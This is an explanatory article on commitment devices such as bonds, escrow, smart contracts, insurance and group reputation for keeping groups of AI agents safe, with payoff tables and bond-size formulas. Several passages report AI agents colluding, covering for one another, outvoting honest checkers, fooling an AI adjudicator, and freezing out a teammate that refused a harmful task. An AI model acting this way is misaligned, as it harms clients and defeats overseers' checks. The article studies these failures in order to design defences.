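# Commitment devices for keeping groups of AI agents safe: bonds, contracts and group reputation

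## What commitment devices for groups of AI agents are

A commitment device is an arrangement that makes a promise impossible to break or leaves whoever breaks it worse off. For example, a builder may leave a deposit with a client, or a buyer may pay into an account that the seller cannot touch until the goods arrive. AI agents are programs, today mostly built on language models, that plan and carry out tasks such as ordering goods or writing software. They increasingly work and trade with one another, often for people who have never met, and researchers have proposed similar ways to hold groups of them to their promises. Four devices recur in the proposals: bonds, limits on actions, payments that depend on outcomes, and reputation shared by a group. Whatever is at risk usually belongs to the agent's operator, the person or company that runs the agent and owns the money it handles.

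### One task, three operators

Suppose an investment fund offers $3,000 for a report on a retailer's finances and forbids the use of confidential material. Three agents, each run by a different operator, share the job. The first collects news and company filings, the second extracts the figures, and the third analyzes them and writes the report. The first agent finds a leaked sales ledger and downloads it with everything else. The second copies the ledger's figures into a table but drops the column showing where they came from. The third receives only the table and uses it to write the report. The fund now holds stolen information, although no single agent both took the ledger and put it to use.

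The three agents form a coalition, which here means any two or more agents that coordinate their actions, whether to carry out their assigned task or to work against it. Each of the four devices would bind this coalition differently.

A bond, or stake, is an asset that an operator deposits in advance and loses if a breach is proven. Each operator might place $1,000 in escrow, where a third party or a program holds the money until set conditions are met. An adjudicator (a person, a program or an AI model) then decides whether a breach occurred. If the ledger's figures appear in the report, the deposits go to the fund. This loss is called forfeiture, or slashing among blockchain users. Under joint liability, all three operators lose their deposits no matter which agent was at fault, so the third operator has a reason to make its agent check where a table came from.

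An action limit is a contract term that forbids or caps certain actions. For example, the fund could list the websites the first agent may open. It could charge a penalty for each visit to another site, or route the agent's traffic through a gateway that blocks all other sites, which would prevent the download.

An outcome-conditional payment is one whose size depends on what the agents did or what resulted. The fund might pay $600 on delivery and the other $2,400 once a checker has traced every figure to a public filing. The fund could put the money in a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds assets and transfers them when coded conditions are met.

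Group reputation is a shared record of all members' conduct, which outsiders use to decide how to treat each one. If the three operators sell under one name with one rating, they all lose future work because of the ledger.

These devices differ in how much people must know for them to work. The gateway works even if nobody ever learns that the ledger was stolen, though it fails if someone posts the ledger on a permitted site. The bond, the delayed payment and the rating do nothing until somebody discovers the theft.

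### Why checking each agent is not enough

All three agents in the example might well pass if each were tested before being allowed to work, which is the obvious alternative. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, sort group failures into miscoordination (agents with the same goal fail to work together), conflict (agents with different goals fail to work together) and collusion (agents cooperate where they should compete). They warn that work on single-agent safety will not necessarily address any of these.

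An experiment now supports the warning. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared teams with single agents running the same model on 12 tasks: ten consulting proposals modelled on US enforcement cases and two software jobs. The teams served the business goal better but followed the developer's published rules of conduct less closely. Refusals explain part of the ethical gap. A single agent sometimes declined to write a harmful proposal, whereas in a team the willing agents stopped emailing the one that declined and carried on without it. But with Claude Opus 4.1, excluding all refusals only narrowed the gap on a seven-point ethics scale from 2.92 points to 2.27.

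*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) investigates the cause. In one of its tasks, a manager agent and eight coding agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. They were given a cost target and a safety target, but no program could meet both. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. With the less capable Sonnet 4.6, the difference was about one point, and on another task Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of all the models. A good result for one agent is therefore weak evidence about a team of its copies. The researchers attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility: agents kept to their own modules, rarely checked the whole, and often explained problems away or passed them on. The most reliable remedy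 was to combine a written safety specification with one agent that had the authority to fix anything.

Those teams worked for a single employer. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave each user a separate agent. In all four of their environments, the group did worse than a single coordinating agent that served every user. In the environment where agents shared a computing budget, teams of Claude Opus 5 reached 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% for the coordinator. Remedies such as a team lead or stricter instructions worked, but each environment needed a different remedy.

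How much this evidence shows is debatable. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that well-behaved agents can make a badly behaved group, but it concedes that none of the studies it cites for this established that the agents were perfectly aligned beforehand. More importantly for commitment devices, the harm in these experiments came mostly from narrow attention and poor coordination, with little sign of plotting. A penalty deters a party that weighs it, but gives no information to an agent that never looked at the whole system. It might still work indirectly, by giving operators a reason to appoint a safety lead, but the experiments did not test this, since none of the teams had a deposit at stake.

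### The proposal for distributional AGI safety

The fullest plan for combining the four devices comes from Google DeepMind. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) start from the hypothesis that artificial general intelligence (AGI) may first appear as a "patchwork" network of less capable agents that hand tasks to whichever member has the right skill or tool. AGI here means AI that can perform any task humans routinely perform. There might be no clear moment when it arrives this way, so they suggest watching for groups that routinely solve problems, across many fields, that no member could solve alone.

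If the capability is in the network, the safeguards have to be there too. The proposal has four layers. The "primary" one is the design of the market where agents meet, and the others are minimum standards for each agent, monitoring, and regulation. Agents would trade inside a fenced-off marketplace with controlled links to the outside world. To enter, each agent would need a cryptographic identity tied to its owner's verified legal identity, and any agents it created would be tied to the same owner.

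An agent would deposit a bond in escrow before accepting a high-consequence task. If an independent AI overseer verified that the agent had acted maliciously or negligently, the bond would go to the injured party or to an insurance pool. The task's smart contract would encode the price and the limits on computing power and data access, and a failed check would stop payment and trigger human or automated oversight. An AI judge would grade open-ended work, since code cannot. Access would depend on reputation. An agent that breached trust could quickly lose its credentials and have its stake frozen. The reputation record would have to withstand Sybil identities, which are many identities that one party secretly controls.

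Tomašev and colleagues note that the safety checks in their scheme use computing time, so careful agents may lose business to careless ones. They propose a safety certificate that buyers would pay extra for, but admit that the costs and risks of complex tasks are hard to estimate in advance.

All of this is a proposal without experiments. It leaves open how large a bond should be and how often the overseer would err, and it describes many of the measures as "yet to be fully developed in practice". The case for layering also depends on a stated condition that the layers fail for largely unrelated reasons. That looks doubtful for these devices, because the bond and the contract for complex work both depend on an AI judge's verdict, and an agent that can fool the judge escapes both.

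The bond also covers only one agent's malice or negligence, and in the ledger example the third agent may be guilty of neither. In discussing liability, Tomašev and colleagues note that no single agent may be fully responsible for a joint outcome. They cite corporate law, which holds the firm liable as one body, as evidence that this problem can be solved. A bond that worked the same way would have to belong to the coalition, and someone would first have to establish who its members were.

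### Commitment, credibility and the social dilemma

Hammond and colleagues define a commitment as an actor binding itself to a course of action so that going back on it is impossible or carries a significant penalty. They call a commitment credible when others believe the actor will follow through. An actor can make a commitment that is not credible. For example, an operator may lock its money in a contract that the other side cannot read, so the bond does not earn the other side's trust.

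The definition covers both devices that block an action and devices that penalize it. The gateway in the ledger example blocks the action. A bond, a withheld payment or a damaged rating leaves the forbidden action available but penalizes it, so each fails once the gain from a breach exceeds the penalty. The weakness of blocking is that it stays in force even when circumstances change and everyone would prefer to lift it. Hammond and colleagues give the Soviet Union's Perimeter system as an extreme case. It was built to guarantee nuclear retaliation if the leadership were incapacitated, and what made the threat credible also left little chance of calling it off.

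One party can make some commitments alone, for instance by locking up its own money, while others, such as contracts, need the consent of several parties. Commitments can also be unconditional or depend on what others do. Conditional commitments can achieve more, but they are harder to build because the device has to observe the other party's conduct.

In a social dilemma, each agent gains by defecting, but all are better off if everyone cooperates than if everyone defects. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two agents share a job, and each can either check its work (cooperate) or skip the checks (defect). The first number in each cell is the row agent's payoff, and the second is the column agent's.

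| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Either way, Row gets one more point by defecting, and the same holds for Column. So both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium, meaning the only pair of strategies where neither agent can gain by changing its strategy alone. Talking does not help, because each agent still does better by defecting, whatever the other has promised.

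Commitment devices work by changing the table. Blocking defection leaves only the cell where each agent gets 2. If an agent always forfeits 1.5 for defecting, its payoffs from defecting fall to 1.5 and −0.5, and cooperation becomes the better choice whatever the other agent does. Paying each agent 1.5 for cooperating also makes cooperation the better choice, but at someone else's expense. Reputation needs a longer game, in which an agent that gains a point by defecting today loses the cooperation of others later.

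A conditional promise can produce cooperation without any transfer. If Row is bound to cooperate exactly when Column does, Column gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it cooperates. If Row were bound to cooperate regardless, Column would defect and get 3.

However, the table covers only the players. In the ledger example, the three agents cooperated, but other people were harmed. A device that helps agents keep promises to one another can also help them sustain a cartel or make an extortion threat credible.

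### Where enforcement should sit

People who favour such devices disagree about what should back them. Tomašev and colleagues favour the market, arguing that a group of agents may be easier to govern than a single powerful system because overseers can see and regulate transactions between agents but cannot see how a single system reasons.

Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, define agent infrastructure as technical systems and shared protocols outside the agents that attribute actions to agents and their users, shape interactions, and detect and remedy harm. They compare this infrastructure to traffic lights and roundabouts, and training an agent to behave well to driver training. Commitment devices are among the tools for shaping interactions. Examples include escrow, legal contracts and assurance contracts, in which a pledge takes effect only if enough others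 pledge too, as on the funding site Kickstarter. They expect smart contracts to be the more fruitful route in the short term, since one agent can deploy a contract and the other can verify it. The main limit is that many agreements depend on facts about the physical world, such as the condition of a building, which a blockchain cannot reliably access. Also, if a commitment is built into the agent, its user can switch the agent off.

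Advocates of decentralised enforcement doubt that anyone has the standing to run such a system. Ruan and Zhang (2026) observe in *AgentCity* that when agents belong to different owners in different countries, no single party can impose rules on all of them. In their design, the agents propose and vote on rules, which are written as smart contracts on a public blockchain. These contracts "are the law itself". Ordinary software carries out the rules, and humans judge breaches. Agents put up stakes and build reputations, and every sanction ultimately reaches a human owner. Ruan and Zhang call the result "alignment-through-accountability". They expect owners who must answer for their agents to keep them in line, and the whole system to behave well if most owners are reasonable. Much of the argument depends on that condition. The design is also more centralised than its premise suggests, because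 humans write the founding contracts and the system supplies clerk agents whose honesty the other participants have to trust.

Lawyers and economists start with the agent's owner. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, describe two routes without choosing between them. The law could require every agent that enters a contract to be registered to an identified person or company, who would be accountable for everything it does. Or it could treat the agent as a legal person, like a corporation, with its own assets that a court could seize. The first route is difficult because few legal systems hold people liable for acts they could neither foresee nor prevent, and it is hard to foresee what an agent will do with an instruction as broad as "go make $1 million". The second works only if the agent has assets to lose. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) develops the registration idea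 by tying each agent to a legal person and to the documents that define its authority. It also describes a scheme by Werbach, modelled on corporate law, that combines registration with liability protection, a bond and a procedure for disputes.

The four camps are closer than their vocabularies suggest, and their members overlap. Hadfield, for example, is also a senior author of the infrastructure paper. All four want some way to trace an agent to a person or company, because an agent that can drop its name and start over has no reputation to lose. Chan and colleagues would not require this everywhere, though, because losing anonymity has drawbacks. The camps still disagree about who should keep the registry. Tomašev and colleagues accept that some central machinery is necessary but worry that powerful interests, or the agents themselves, could take control of it. Ruan and Zhang would rather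 put the record where no single party controls it.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory can show when a device works, for example when an agent that defects is certain to forfeit more than it gains, but not whether real agents respond to forfeiture as the model assumes. Hadfield and Koh note that some experiments find language models behaving like textbook maximisers, while others cast doubt on whether their preferences are stable at all.

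Experiments with artificial agents test that assumption directly, but the stakes are usually points in a game, and each result covers only the models tested. The gap between one point and 59 in the sepsis task suggests that a result from one model may not hold for another. Tests of automated judging measure only how often an adjudicator misses a breach and how often it causes a false forfeiture, in which an agent that did not breach loses its bond. Bonds would need low error rates to work, but low error rates would not show that bonds deter anyone.

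Records of systems in use cover cases with real money and real adversaries, but they rarely include a comparison with the same system without the device, and they omit breaches that nobody detected. The human record of bonds and joint liability is much longer and covers higher stakes. It applies less well to software agents, because an operator can delete an agent and launch a copy under another name, whereas a borrower who defaults on a village lending group still has to live in the village.

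## Theory: how large a bond must be to deter one agent

The simplest case has one agent, one bond and one chance to breach. For now, treat the agent and its operator as a single party that cares only about how much money it makes on average. Let *g* be the party's gain from a breach, *S* its bond, and *p* the probability that an adjudicator proves the breach and takes the whole bond. A breach brings in *g* and costs *pS* on average, so it does not pay if

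*pS* > *g*, which is the same as *S* > *g*/*p*.

Suppose a breach is worth $10,000 to an agent and adjudicators prove one breach in four. The bond must then exceed $10,000/0.25 = $40,000, four times the gain, because the agent loses it for only one breach in four. At the same rate, a $1,000 deposit like those in the ledger example deters only breaches worth less than $250.

The formula assumes that the party keeps its gain even when it loses its bond. If the adjudicator could also take back the gain, a bond above $30,000 would be enough. A fee held in escrow counts towards the bond, since the party loses it on a proven breach, but fees are often too small. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a payment standard that relies on escrow alone when the client risks only the fee, as with a slide deck. When the agent needs the client's money before anyone can check its work,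 as in trading, the standard adds an underwriter, who promises to reimburse losses and may demand collateral from the agent's provider.

The minimum bond depends heavily on *p*, which designers often have to assume. Ruan and Zhang, for instance, calculate AgentCity's stakes from base detection rates of 0.33, 0.50 and 0.67. For a $10,000 gain, the minimum bond is about $30,000 at the lowest rate and about $15,000 at the highest. Agents that breach together also change the calculation, because they can share the gain and cover for one another.

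### Honest agents lose bonds too

Adjudicators also punish the innocent. Let *q* be the probability of a false forfeiture. An honest agent now loses *qS* on average, while a dishonest one gains *g* and loses *pS*. Honesty pays better if

(*p* − *q*)*S* > *g*.

If *q* is 0.01, the minimum bond in the example rises only slightly, to 10,000/0.24, or about $41,667. But an honest agent expects to lose about $417 per task, and it will leave if the task earns less than that. An agent that could make $20,000 from a breach would stay, because its expected forfeiture is only $10,417. False forfeitures therefore drive away honest agents, which are the most valuable to a market.

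Huang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *BE-CTDE*, prove a more general version of this condition. In their system, devices such as warehouse vehicles learn a shared policy together. Software compares each device's moves with the recommended ones, and a device that strays much further from them than the others do loses its stake. The rest get their stakes back with a reward. If every agent that keeps its stake gets the same reward *b*, whether or not it was honest, the condition becomes (*p* − *q*)(*S* + *b*) > *g*. A $5,000 reward would lower the minimum bond in the example to $36,667. It would also more than repay honest agents for false forfeitures, though someone has to fund it. The proof covers a single round and an agent that maximises its expected return.

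The table shows how the two error rates affect a bond against a $10,000 gain, with no reward.

| Chance of proving a breach (*p*) | Chance of false forfeiture (*q*) | Minimum bond | Honest agent's expected loss per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | $40,000 | $0 |
| 0.25 | 0.01 | $41,667 | $417 |
| 0.25 | 0.05 | $50,000 | $2,500 |
| 0.10 | 0.01 | $111,111 | $1,111 |
| 0.10 | 0.05 | $200,000 | $10,000 |

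At the minimum bond, an honest agent loses an average of *g*/(*p*/*q* − 1), so for a given *g* the loss depends only on the ratio *p*/*q*. If an adjudicator is twice as likely to punish a guilty agent as an innocent one, honest agents lose as much on average as a breach is worth. Spot checks save on checking without changing this ratio, but they require more capital. For example, halving the number of checks halves both *p* and *q*, which doubles the bond to $83,333 and leaves the honest agent's average loss at $417.

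Another way to spare honest participants is to take their record into account. In *TRUST* (2026), a design for decentralised AI services, human auditors stake money on their votes. Auditors who vote against the consensus may lose money, but this becomes less likely as their reputation rises. An honest auditor with a good record therefore loses less on average from occasional mistakes. However, an auditor who built up a good record in order to sell one vote is also less likely to lose money.

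### The cost of tying up money

An operator cannot use money for anything else while it is locked in a bond. At an interest rate of 8% a year, locking up $41,667 for a month costs about $278. With the $417 cost of false forfeitures included, an honest operator needs to earn about $694 on the task to break even.

The cost of posting a bond also limits how large it can be. If the task pays $500, an honest operator will post at most $30,000, because a larger bond would cost more than the job pays. But deterring a breach requires at least $41,667, so no bond would both prevent the breach and keep honest operators in the market. The only remedies are to pay more, judge breaches more accurately, release the bond sooner or reduce what an agent can gain from a breach.

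An agent that runs several tasks at once needs a larger bond. In *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) let an agent start a new action only if its bond covers the most that action could cost plus the exposure from all its open actions. This rule stops an operator from pledging the same dollar twice, but ten simultaneous tasks with the same maximum cost need ten times the bond of one.

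A very large bond might encourage breaches. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) models an agent that compares a one-time gain from cheating with its future income from honest work. If the cost of tying up capital in the bond takes most of the agent's fee, honest work is worth little, and the agent has less to lose by cheating and leaving. The paper's main result assumes that the fee always exceeds this cost, which rules the problem out, but the paper raises it as a possibility if the assumption fails.

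Large stakes also keep out small entrants. Oderbolz, Marosvölgyi and Hafner (2024), in *Towards an Optimal Staking Design*, compared seven blockchains whose transaction checkers must post stakes. Ethereum's minimum stake averaged about $70,000 between 2021 and 2023, while Cardano, Cosmos and Solana had no minimum. They estimate that severe slashing and long lock-up periods reduce the share of coins that holders stake. Seven blockchains that differ in many other ways are thin evidence, but the estimated effects are in the direction the theory predicts.

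### Whose money is at stake

In practice, the money lost when an agent misbehaves usually belongs to somebody else. If it belongs to the operator, the bond works by influencing the operator's earlier decisions about which model to use, what the agent can access and how closely to check its work. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) discusses a liability rule that also targets the people and companies that design, deploy and supervise agents.

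The same formula also gives the most an operator would spend on a safeguard. Suppose a safeguard lowers the chance of a breach from 5% to 1%. It saves the operator 0.04 × (*p* − *q*)*S*, or $400 per task with the $41,667 bond, so the operator will install it if it costs less than $400 per task. This incentive fits the problem seen in the team experiments described earlier, where inattention caused most of the harm and few agents schemed.

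But producing enough care takes a much larger bond. If each breach does $200,000 of damage, the safeguard prevents $8,000 of expected harm per task, yet the operator would still pay only $400 for it. For the operator to value it at $8,000, the bond would have to be about $833,000. The bond needed to produce enough care therefore depends on the size of the harm, which does not appear in the condition for deterring a deliberate breach.

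A bond can also come out of a budget that the agent controls. Losing it leaves the agent with less to spend on its task. That affects the agent's choices only if it plans its spending ahead, and the operator can refill the account. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) points out that developers generally do not aim to make such agents rational, so an agent may not weigh costs as the formula assumes. If the "bond" is only a number in a prompt, nobody loses anything, though a model may still act as if the loss were real.

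A bond can stop even an agent that ignores penalties, because the agent eventually runs out of money. In the design by Huang and colleagues, each agent stakes from its own balance every round and permanently loses its influence over the shared policy once the balance falls below a minimum. They prove that this happens in finite expected time if the chance of losing the stake stays above a threshold in every round. For eight agents and a 10% reward, the threshold is 1/11 if the system destroys all forfeited stakes and 1/3 if the other agents share them. With no sharing, an agent that starts with ten stakes, must keep at least one, and loses its stake half the time is out within about 22 rounds on average. The proof assumes that nobody tops up the balance. It also doesn't cover Sybil identities, so it does not apply if an operator can relaunch its agent under a new name. If honest agents wrongly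 forfeit their stakes less than 1/11 of the time, their balances don't shrink on average, but an unlucky run can still push one out.

### Operators with few assets

A fine imposed after a breach can take only what the operator still has. Suppose an operator with $15,000 faces a $40,000 fine, and the detection rate is 0.25. It expects to lose a quarter of its $15,000, or $3,750, so a breach that gains it $10,000 is still profitable, and raising the fine makes no difference. Economists call such an operator judgment-proof.

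*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reviews the evidence from environmental liability and finds strong signs that judgment-proof firms take too little care. Trout credits the economist Randolph Beard with identifying an effect that can offset this problem. A firm that would go bankrupt after an accident would lose its money to the victims anyway, so spending some of it on precautions costs the firm less than it seems. But the effect applies only to precautions that make accidents less likely, and it matters little when the accident is already rare, so it does not help with catastrophes.

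Collecting the bond in advance prevents operators from pledging money they don't have, but it also excludes those who can't post the full amount, such as the operator with $15,000 who needs $41,667. If regulators lower the bond to admit small firms, it is again too small to deter them. Texas instead required all its oil and gas operators to post bonds, and some small firms left.

Rich operators can also shield their assets by giving each agent its own company. *How to Count AIs* (2026) predicts that owners will want some such separation, since few would trust an agent with all their accounts. It proposes holding agents in special corporations whose owners would have ordinary limited liability. Victims could then find out more easily who owes them money, but they could collect only what the corporation holds.

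A bond that cannot be increased deters the agent only if the agent's possible gain is small enough. For example, a $15,000 bond is enough when *p* − *q* is 0.24 and the agent can gain less than $3,600. A small operator could therefore start with small jobs.

### Harm that money cannot undo

A bond can compensate a victim only if it is at least as large as the harm and money can make up for that harm. Bindschaedler and colleagues class some agent actions as reversible, such as editing a file with saved versions, and others as compensable. For example, if an agent deletes too much of a database, the operator can restore a backup and pay for the lost rows and downtime. The researchers do not count leaks, stolen data, irreversible transfers or physical effects as compensable, however large the bond, and recommend requiring explicit approval before such actions.

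The scheme first tries to repair the damage, then pays compensation for what remains. In a simulation of database failures, it cut uncompensated harm by about 50 percentage points compared with permission checks and local recovery alone. A conventional escrow account run by one company did equally well, so the blockchain did not increase the amount recovered. The blockchain matters only if the parties do not trust one company to hold and release the money. The simulation measured compensation, so it is not evidence that bonds deter agents from causing harm.

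A bond may still deter an irreversible act, since deterrence depends on what the agent stands to lose, but if the bond fails even once, the harm cannot be undone. In the ledger example, the fund would still have the information it had read after the deposits were forfeited. Where one breach in a thousand is unacceptable, there is a stronger case for blocking the action than for relying on a bond.

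### Budget ceilings and capped liability

*The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (Baxi, 2026) proposes limiting what each agent can put at risk. Three audits test whether an agent keeps to constraints, resists fabricated information and handles ethical dilemmas under pressure. The agent's worst result determines its tier, and each tier has a budget ceiling. Audit certificates lose force over time, and agents also face random re-audits.

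Baxi suggests enforcing the ceilings with compute bonds, in which an agent deposits computing resources and forfeits them for a violation, or with escrow and public audit records. The paper leaves the design of all these for later, so it contains no formula for the size of a bond. Its theorems are about other matters:

- An agent's total contract penalties never exceed its tier's ceiling. This follows directly from the rule that imposes the ceiling, and it limits what the agent can owe, which may be far less than the damage it can do.
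- Agents profit more from passing stricter audits than from becoming more capable. The proof assumes that higher tiers pay better and that capability has no effect on earnings within a tier, which is hard to believe of a competitive market.
- The economy's average safety, weighted by each agent's exposure, never falls as it grows. This is false as stated. If one agent has an exposure of 100 and a safety score of 0.9, adding a second with an exposure of 10 and a score of 0.5 lowers the average to about 0.86.

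The ceilings may still be useful, since they reduce the gain a bond has to outweigh. But they do this only if they cover everything the agent can take, including data and access as well as money.

Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026), in *Resourced Authority*, tie permission to operate an AI agent to a bond. People affected by the agent contribute money to authorise it or to halt it. If support is broad enough, the system issues a licence for a limited amount of computing power, below a ceiling set by outside safety evaluators. The company deploying the agent posts a bond and loses it if an authorised run causes verified harm. The money goes to people who suffered that harm and had paid to halt the agent. In return, the company's liability is capped at the bond if the agent stayed within its authorised limits, and uncapped if it did not.

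The cap gives companies a reason to join and stay within the limits, but it weakens their reason to be careful within them. If a company posts a $50,000 bond and causes $200,000 of harm, it bears only a quarter of the damage. Even a rich company then has no more reason to be careful than one that owns only $50,000. The bond therefore has to be close to the worst harm possible within the limits, but Chandra and colleagues give no method for calculating it.

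The paper's proofs are about the voting: people contribute only to the side they favour, have no reason to delay, and together authorise the agent when its support is sufficiently broad. The last result assumes that everyone's preferences are common knowledge. The paper also assumes a way to tell real people from Sybil identities and a trusted process for deciding whether harm occurred. It excludes irreversible harm, and the main problem it leaves open is how to handle an agent that manipulates the people voting on it.

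### Insurance in place of the agent's own bond

*Insured Agents* (Hu and Chen, 2025) addresses the shortage of capital by having an insurer post the stake. The agent pays a premium, may post a smaller deposit as a deductible, and lets the insurer inspect its private logs. A user who suffers a loss files a claim. If the insurer refuses to pay, the user can post a bond and take the dispute to a verifier, and the losing side forfeits its bond.

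An equilibrium provably exists in which the agent is honest and the insurer pays every valid claim, under three conditions. Disputing a wrongful refusal must be worth the verifier's fee. The insurer's stake must cover the user's loss, and the agent's deductible plus the value of its future business must exceed its gain from misbehaving.

The insurer's stake compensates the victim. It does not appear in the condition on the agent's gain because deterrence depends on what the agent's side would lose. Hu and Chen also assume that the verifier never errs, so *p* is 1 and *q* is 0. With a $10,000 gain and a $5,000 deductible, future business worth just over $5,000 is then enough to deter the agent. If the verifier proved only one breach in four, that business would have to be worth over $35,000.

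The main argument for insurance is therefore that it could raise *p* and improve care. An insurer with its own money at stake has reason to inspect agents and charge careless ones more. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, adds that premiums make an operator with few assets pay for expected losses in advance, in instalments it can afford. But insurance also creates moral hazard, because an insured party has less reason to prevent losses. According to Trout, insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's monitoring outweighs this effect. Judgment-proof operators also have little reason to buy cover for losses they would never pay, so the law would have to require it.

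*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) avoids moral hazard by having the agent's provider fund the reserve. The provider might promise that its assistant will email only people on a given list, and deposit money before anyone uses the assistant. This is closer to a bond than to insurance, and a small provider still has to raise the capital.

Insurers also depend on failures being mostly independent. Suppose one insurer covers 100 agents, each with a 1% chance of causing a $40,000 loss. If the failures are unrelated, the chance of more than five losses is below one in a thousand, so $200,000 in reserve is almost always enough. If all 100 are copies of one model with the same flaw, there could be a 1% chance that they all fail at once and cost $4 million. The expected loss is $40,000 in both cases, but a simultaneous failure would bankrupt the insurer and leave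 most claims unpaid. Hu and Chen's solvency condition covers only one interaction at a time, and they list failures from shared models as an open problem.

Detection can also fail when the agents are copies of one another. The detector that Huang and colleagues use flags agents that stray unusually far compared with the rest of the group, so if every agent strays by the same amount, it flags none. An AI adjudicator built on the same model as the agents might share their blind spot, and *p* would then be lowest for the most harmful failures.

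The supply of insurance is also uncertain. Afroze reports in *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners* that large insurers such as AIG and W.R. Berkley are moving to exclude AI liabilities from standard corporate policies, and that specialised cover is still scarce. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* finds that existing policies mostly cover the risk from agents without pricing it. It predicts that agents will become harder to insure because their capabilities appear to be growing faster than their reliability. An operator that cannot fund its own bond may therefore struggle to find anyone else who will.

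## Theory: bonds against a coalition, and the coalition's own bonds

The condition *S* > *g*/*p* assumes that an agent acts alone. Members of a coalition can share the gain, cover for one another, pay the adjudicator to overlook a breach, or use their own bonds to keep one another quiet.

### Sharing the gain and hiding the breach

When a coalition divides its gain, each member is easier to deter. *ECO/CPO-DAG* (2026), a design for catching false records in supply chains, considers *k* parties who falsify one event together, split a single gain *g* equally and each stake *S*. If they are caught with probability *p* and keep the gain even then, each does better by staying honest when *S* > *g*/(*kp*). For a $10,000 breach that adjudicators prove one time in four, a lone agent needs a bond above $40,000, while four partners need just over $10,000 each, so the total at risk is the same.

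If the partners cover for one another, however, *p* falls. If their silence cuts it from 0.25 to 0.05, for example, each of the four needs a bond above $50,000. *ECO/CPO-DAG* leaves this kind of collusion out of its formula and assumes instead that one honest observer is enough to expose a lie.

A bigger group may also be easier to catch. *TEE-BFT* (2025), a model of collusion among data-centre operators, treats every member as another possible leak. If each member has an independent 10% chance of exposing the plot, a group of four has a 34% chance of being detected and a group of ten has a 65% chance. Which effect is stronger depends on who holds the evidence. Extra members leave more traces in records the coalition doesn't control, but agents that share a task are often the only witnesses to what the others did.

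Joint liability can make those witnesses less willing to speak. Suppose the third operator in the ledger example learns, after delivering the report, where the figures came from. It will lose its $1,000 deposit if it tells the fund, but if it says nothing, it will lose the deposit only if somebody else finds out. A scheme that needs members to testify therefore has to give those who do so better treatment than the rest.

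### AgentCity's stake condition

Ruan and Zhang include coalitions when they calculate the stakes for AgentCity. The system has three kinds of check. Software can compare a digital fingerprint of the output with the expected one, three agents can do the same task and the system accepts any result that two of them agree on, or a person can review the work. The table shows the detection probabilities they assume and plan to test later.

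| Type of attack | Fingerprint check | Agreement of two agents in three | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substituting a different output | about 1 | about 1 | about 1 |
| Right format, wrong meaning | about 0 | 0.33–0.67 | 0.70–0.90 |
| Misusing computing resources | about 0 | about 0 | 0.20–0.40 |
| Deliberate delay | about 0 | 0.67 | 0.90 or more |

The stake must exceed the expected profit from cheating divided by (average detection probability × share of the stake forfeited). For output with the wrong meaning, Ruan and Zhang assume that each of the three agents has an independent 12% chance of being willing to collude, and that each honest agent has a 50% chance of noticing the problem. The chance of detection is 87.5% with three honest agents, 75% with two, and zero with one, because the two colluders outvote the honest agent. Weighted by the probability of each case, the average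 is 80.5%. A conviction takes about a third of the stake, so a $100,000 mission needs a stake of $376,259.

Averaging is misleading because it assumes that collusion happens by chance. Two agents that have agreed to cheat know they hold the majority, so their chance of detection is zero and no stake will deter them. If willingness to cheat is random across agents, such a pair occurs only about 4% of the time, but an operator that can get two of its own agents onto the job can create one deliberately.

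Ruan and Zhang acknowledge that detection falls to zero at this point and recommend five checkers for valuable missions. With five, a coalition needs three members and the stake falls to $324,293, but checking costs 1.67 times as much. If the original three checkers all make the same mistakes, perhaps because they run on the same model, average detection drops to 48% and the stake rises to $631,145. The prototype's stakes are far smaller, and Ruan and Zhang estimate that these stakes deter only gains below about ten cents.

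### Paying members to report one another

Another approach is to make betrayal profitable. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Secret*, propose a reporting game for robots that share tasks:

1. Every robot pays an honesty deposit *D* when it joins.
2. A member of a coalition can report its partners before their plan does any damage. It puts down a second deposit, also of *D*, with the report.
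3. The system's manager watches the accused robots. If they behave as the report predicted, they lose their honesty deposits to the first robot that reported them.
4. If they don't, the reporter loses its second deposit.

Suppose 12 robots share 720 jobs equally, so each does 60. Each job pays $100 and costs $50 to do, so an honest robot makes $3,000. If four robots collude to take all the work, each does 180 jobs and makes $9,000. If each robot's deposit is *D*, a member that reports its three partners receives 3*D*. For reporting to pay at least as well as colluding, 3*D* must be at least $9,000, so *D* must be at least $3,000. For a coalition of *n* members, the minimum deposit is each member's payoff from collusion divided by *n* − 1. This is slightly cautious because it ignores any honest pay the reporter might still earn.

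Deterring small coalitions takes much larger deposits. If two robots take all the work, they make $18,000 each. A robot that reports the collusion can collect from only one partner, so *D* must be at least $18,000. The manager doesn't know in advance how many robots will collude, so Liu and colleagues propose a general minimum based on the two-robot case, equal to half the total number of tasks multiplied by the profit per task. Each of the 12 robots would then have to lock up $18,000 for the chance to earn $3,000 honestly.

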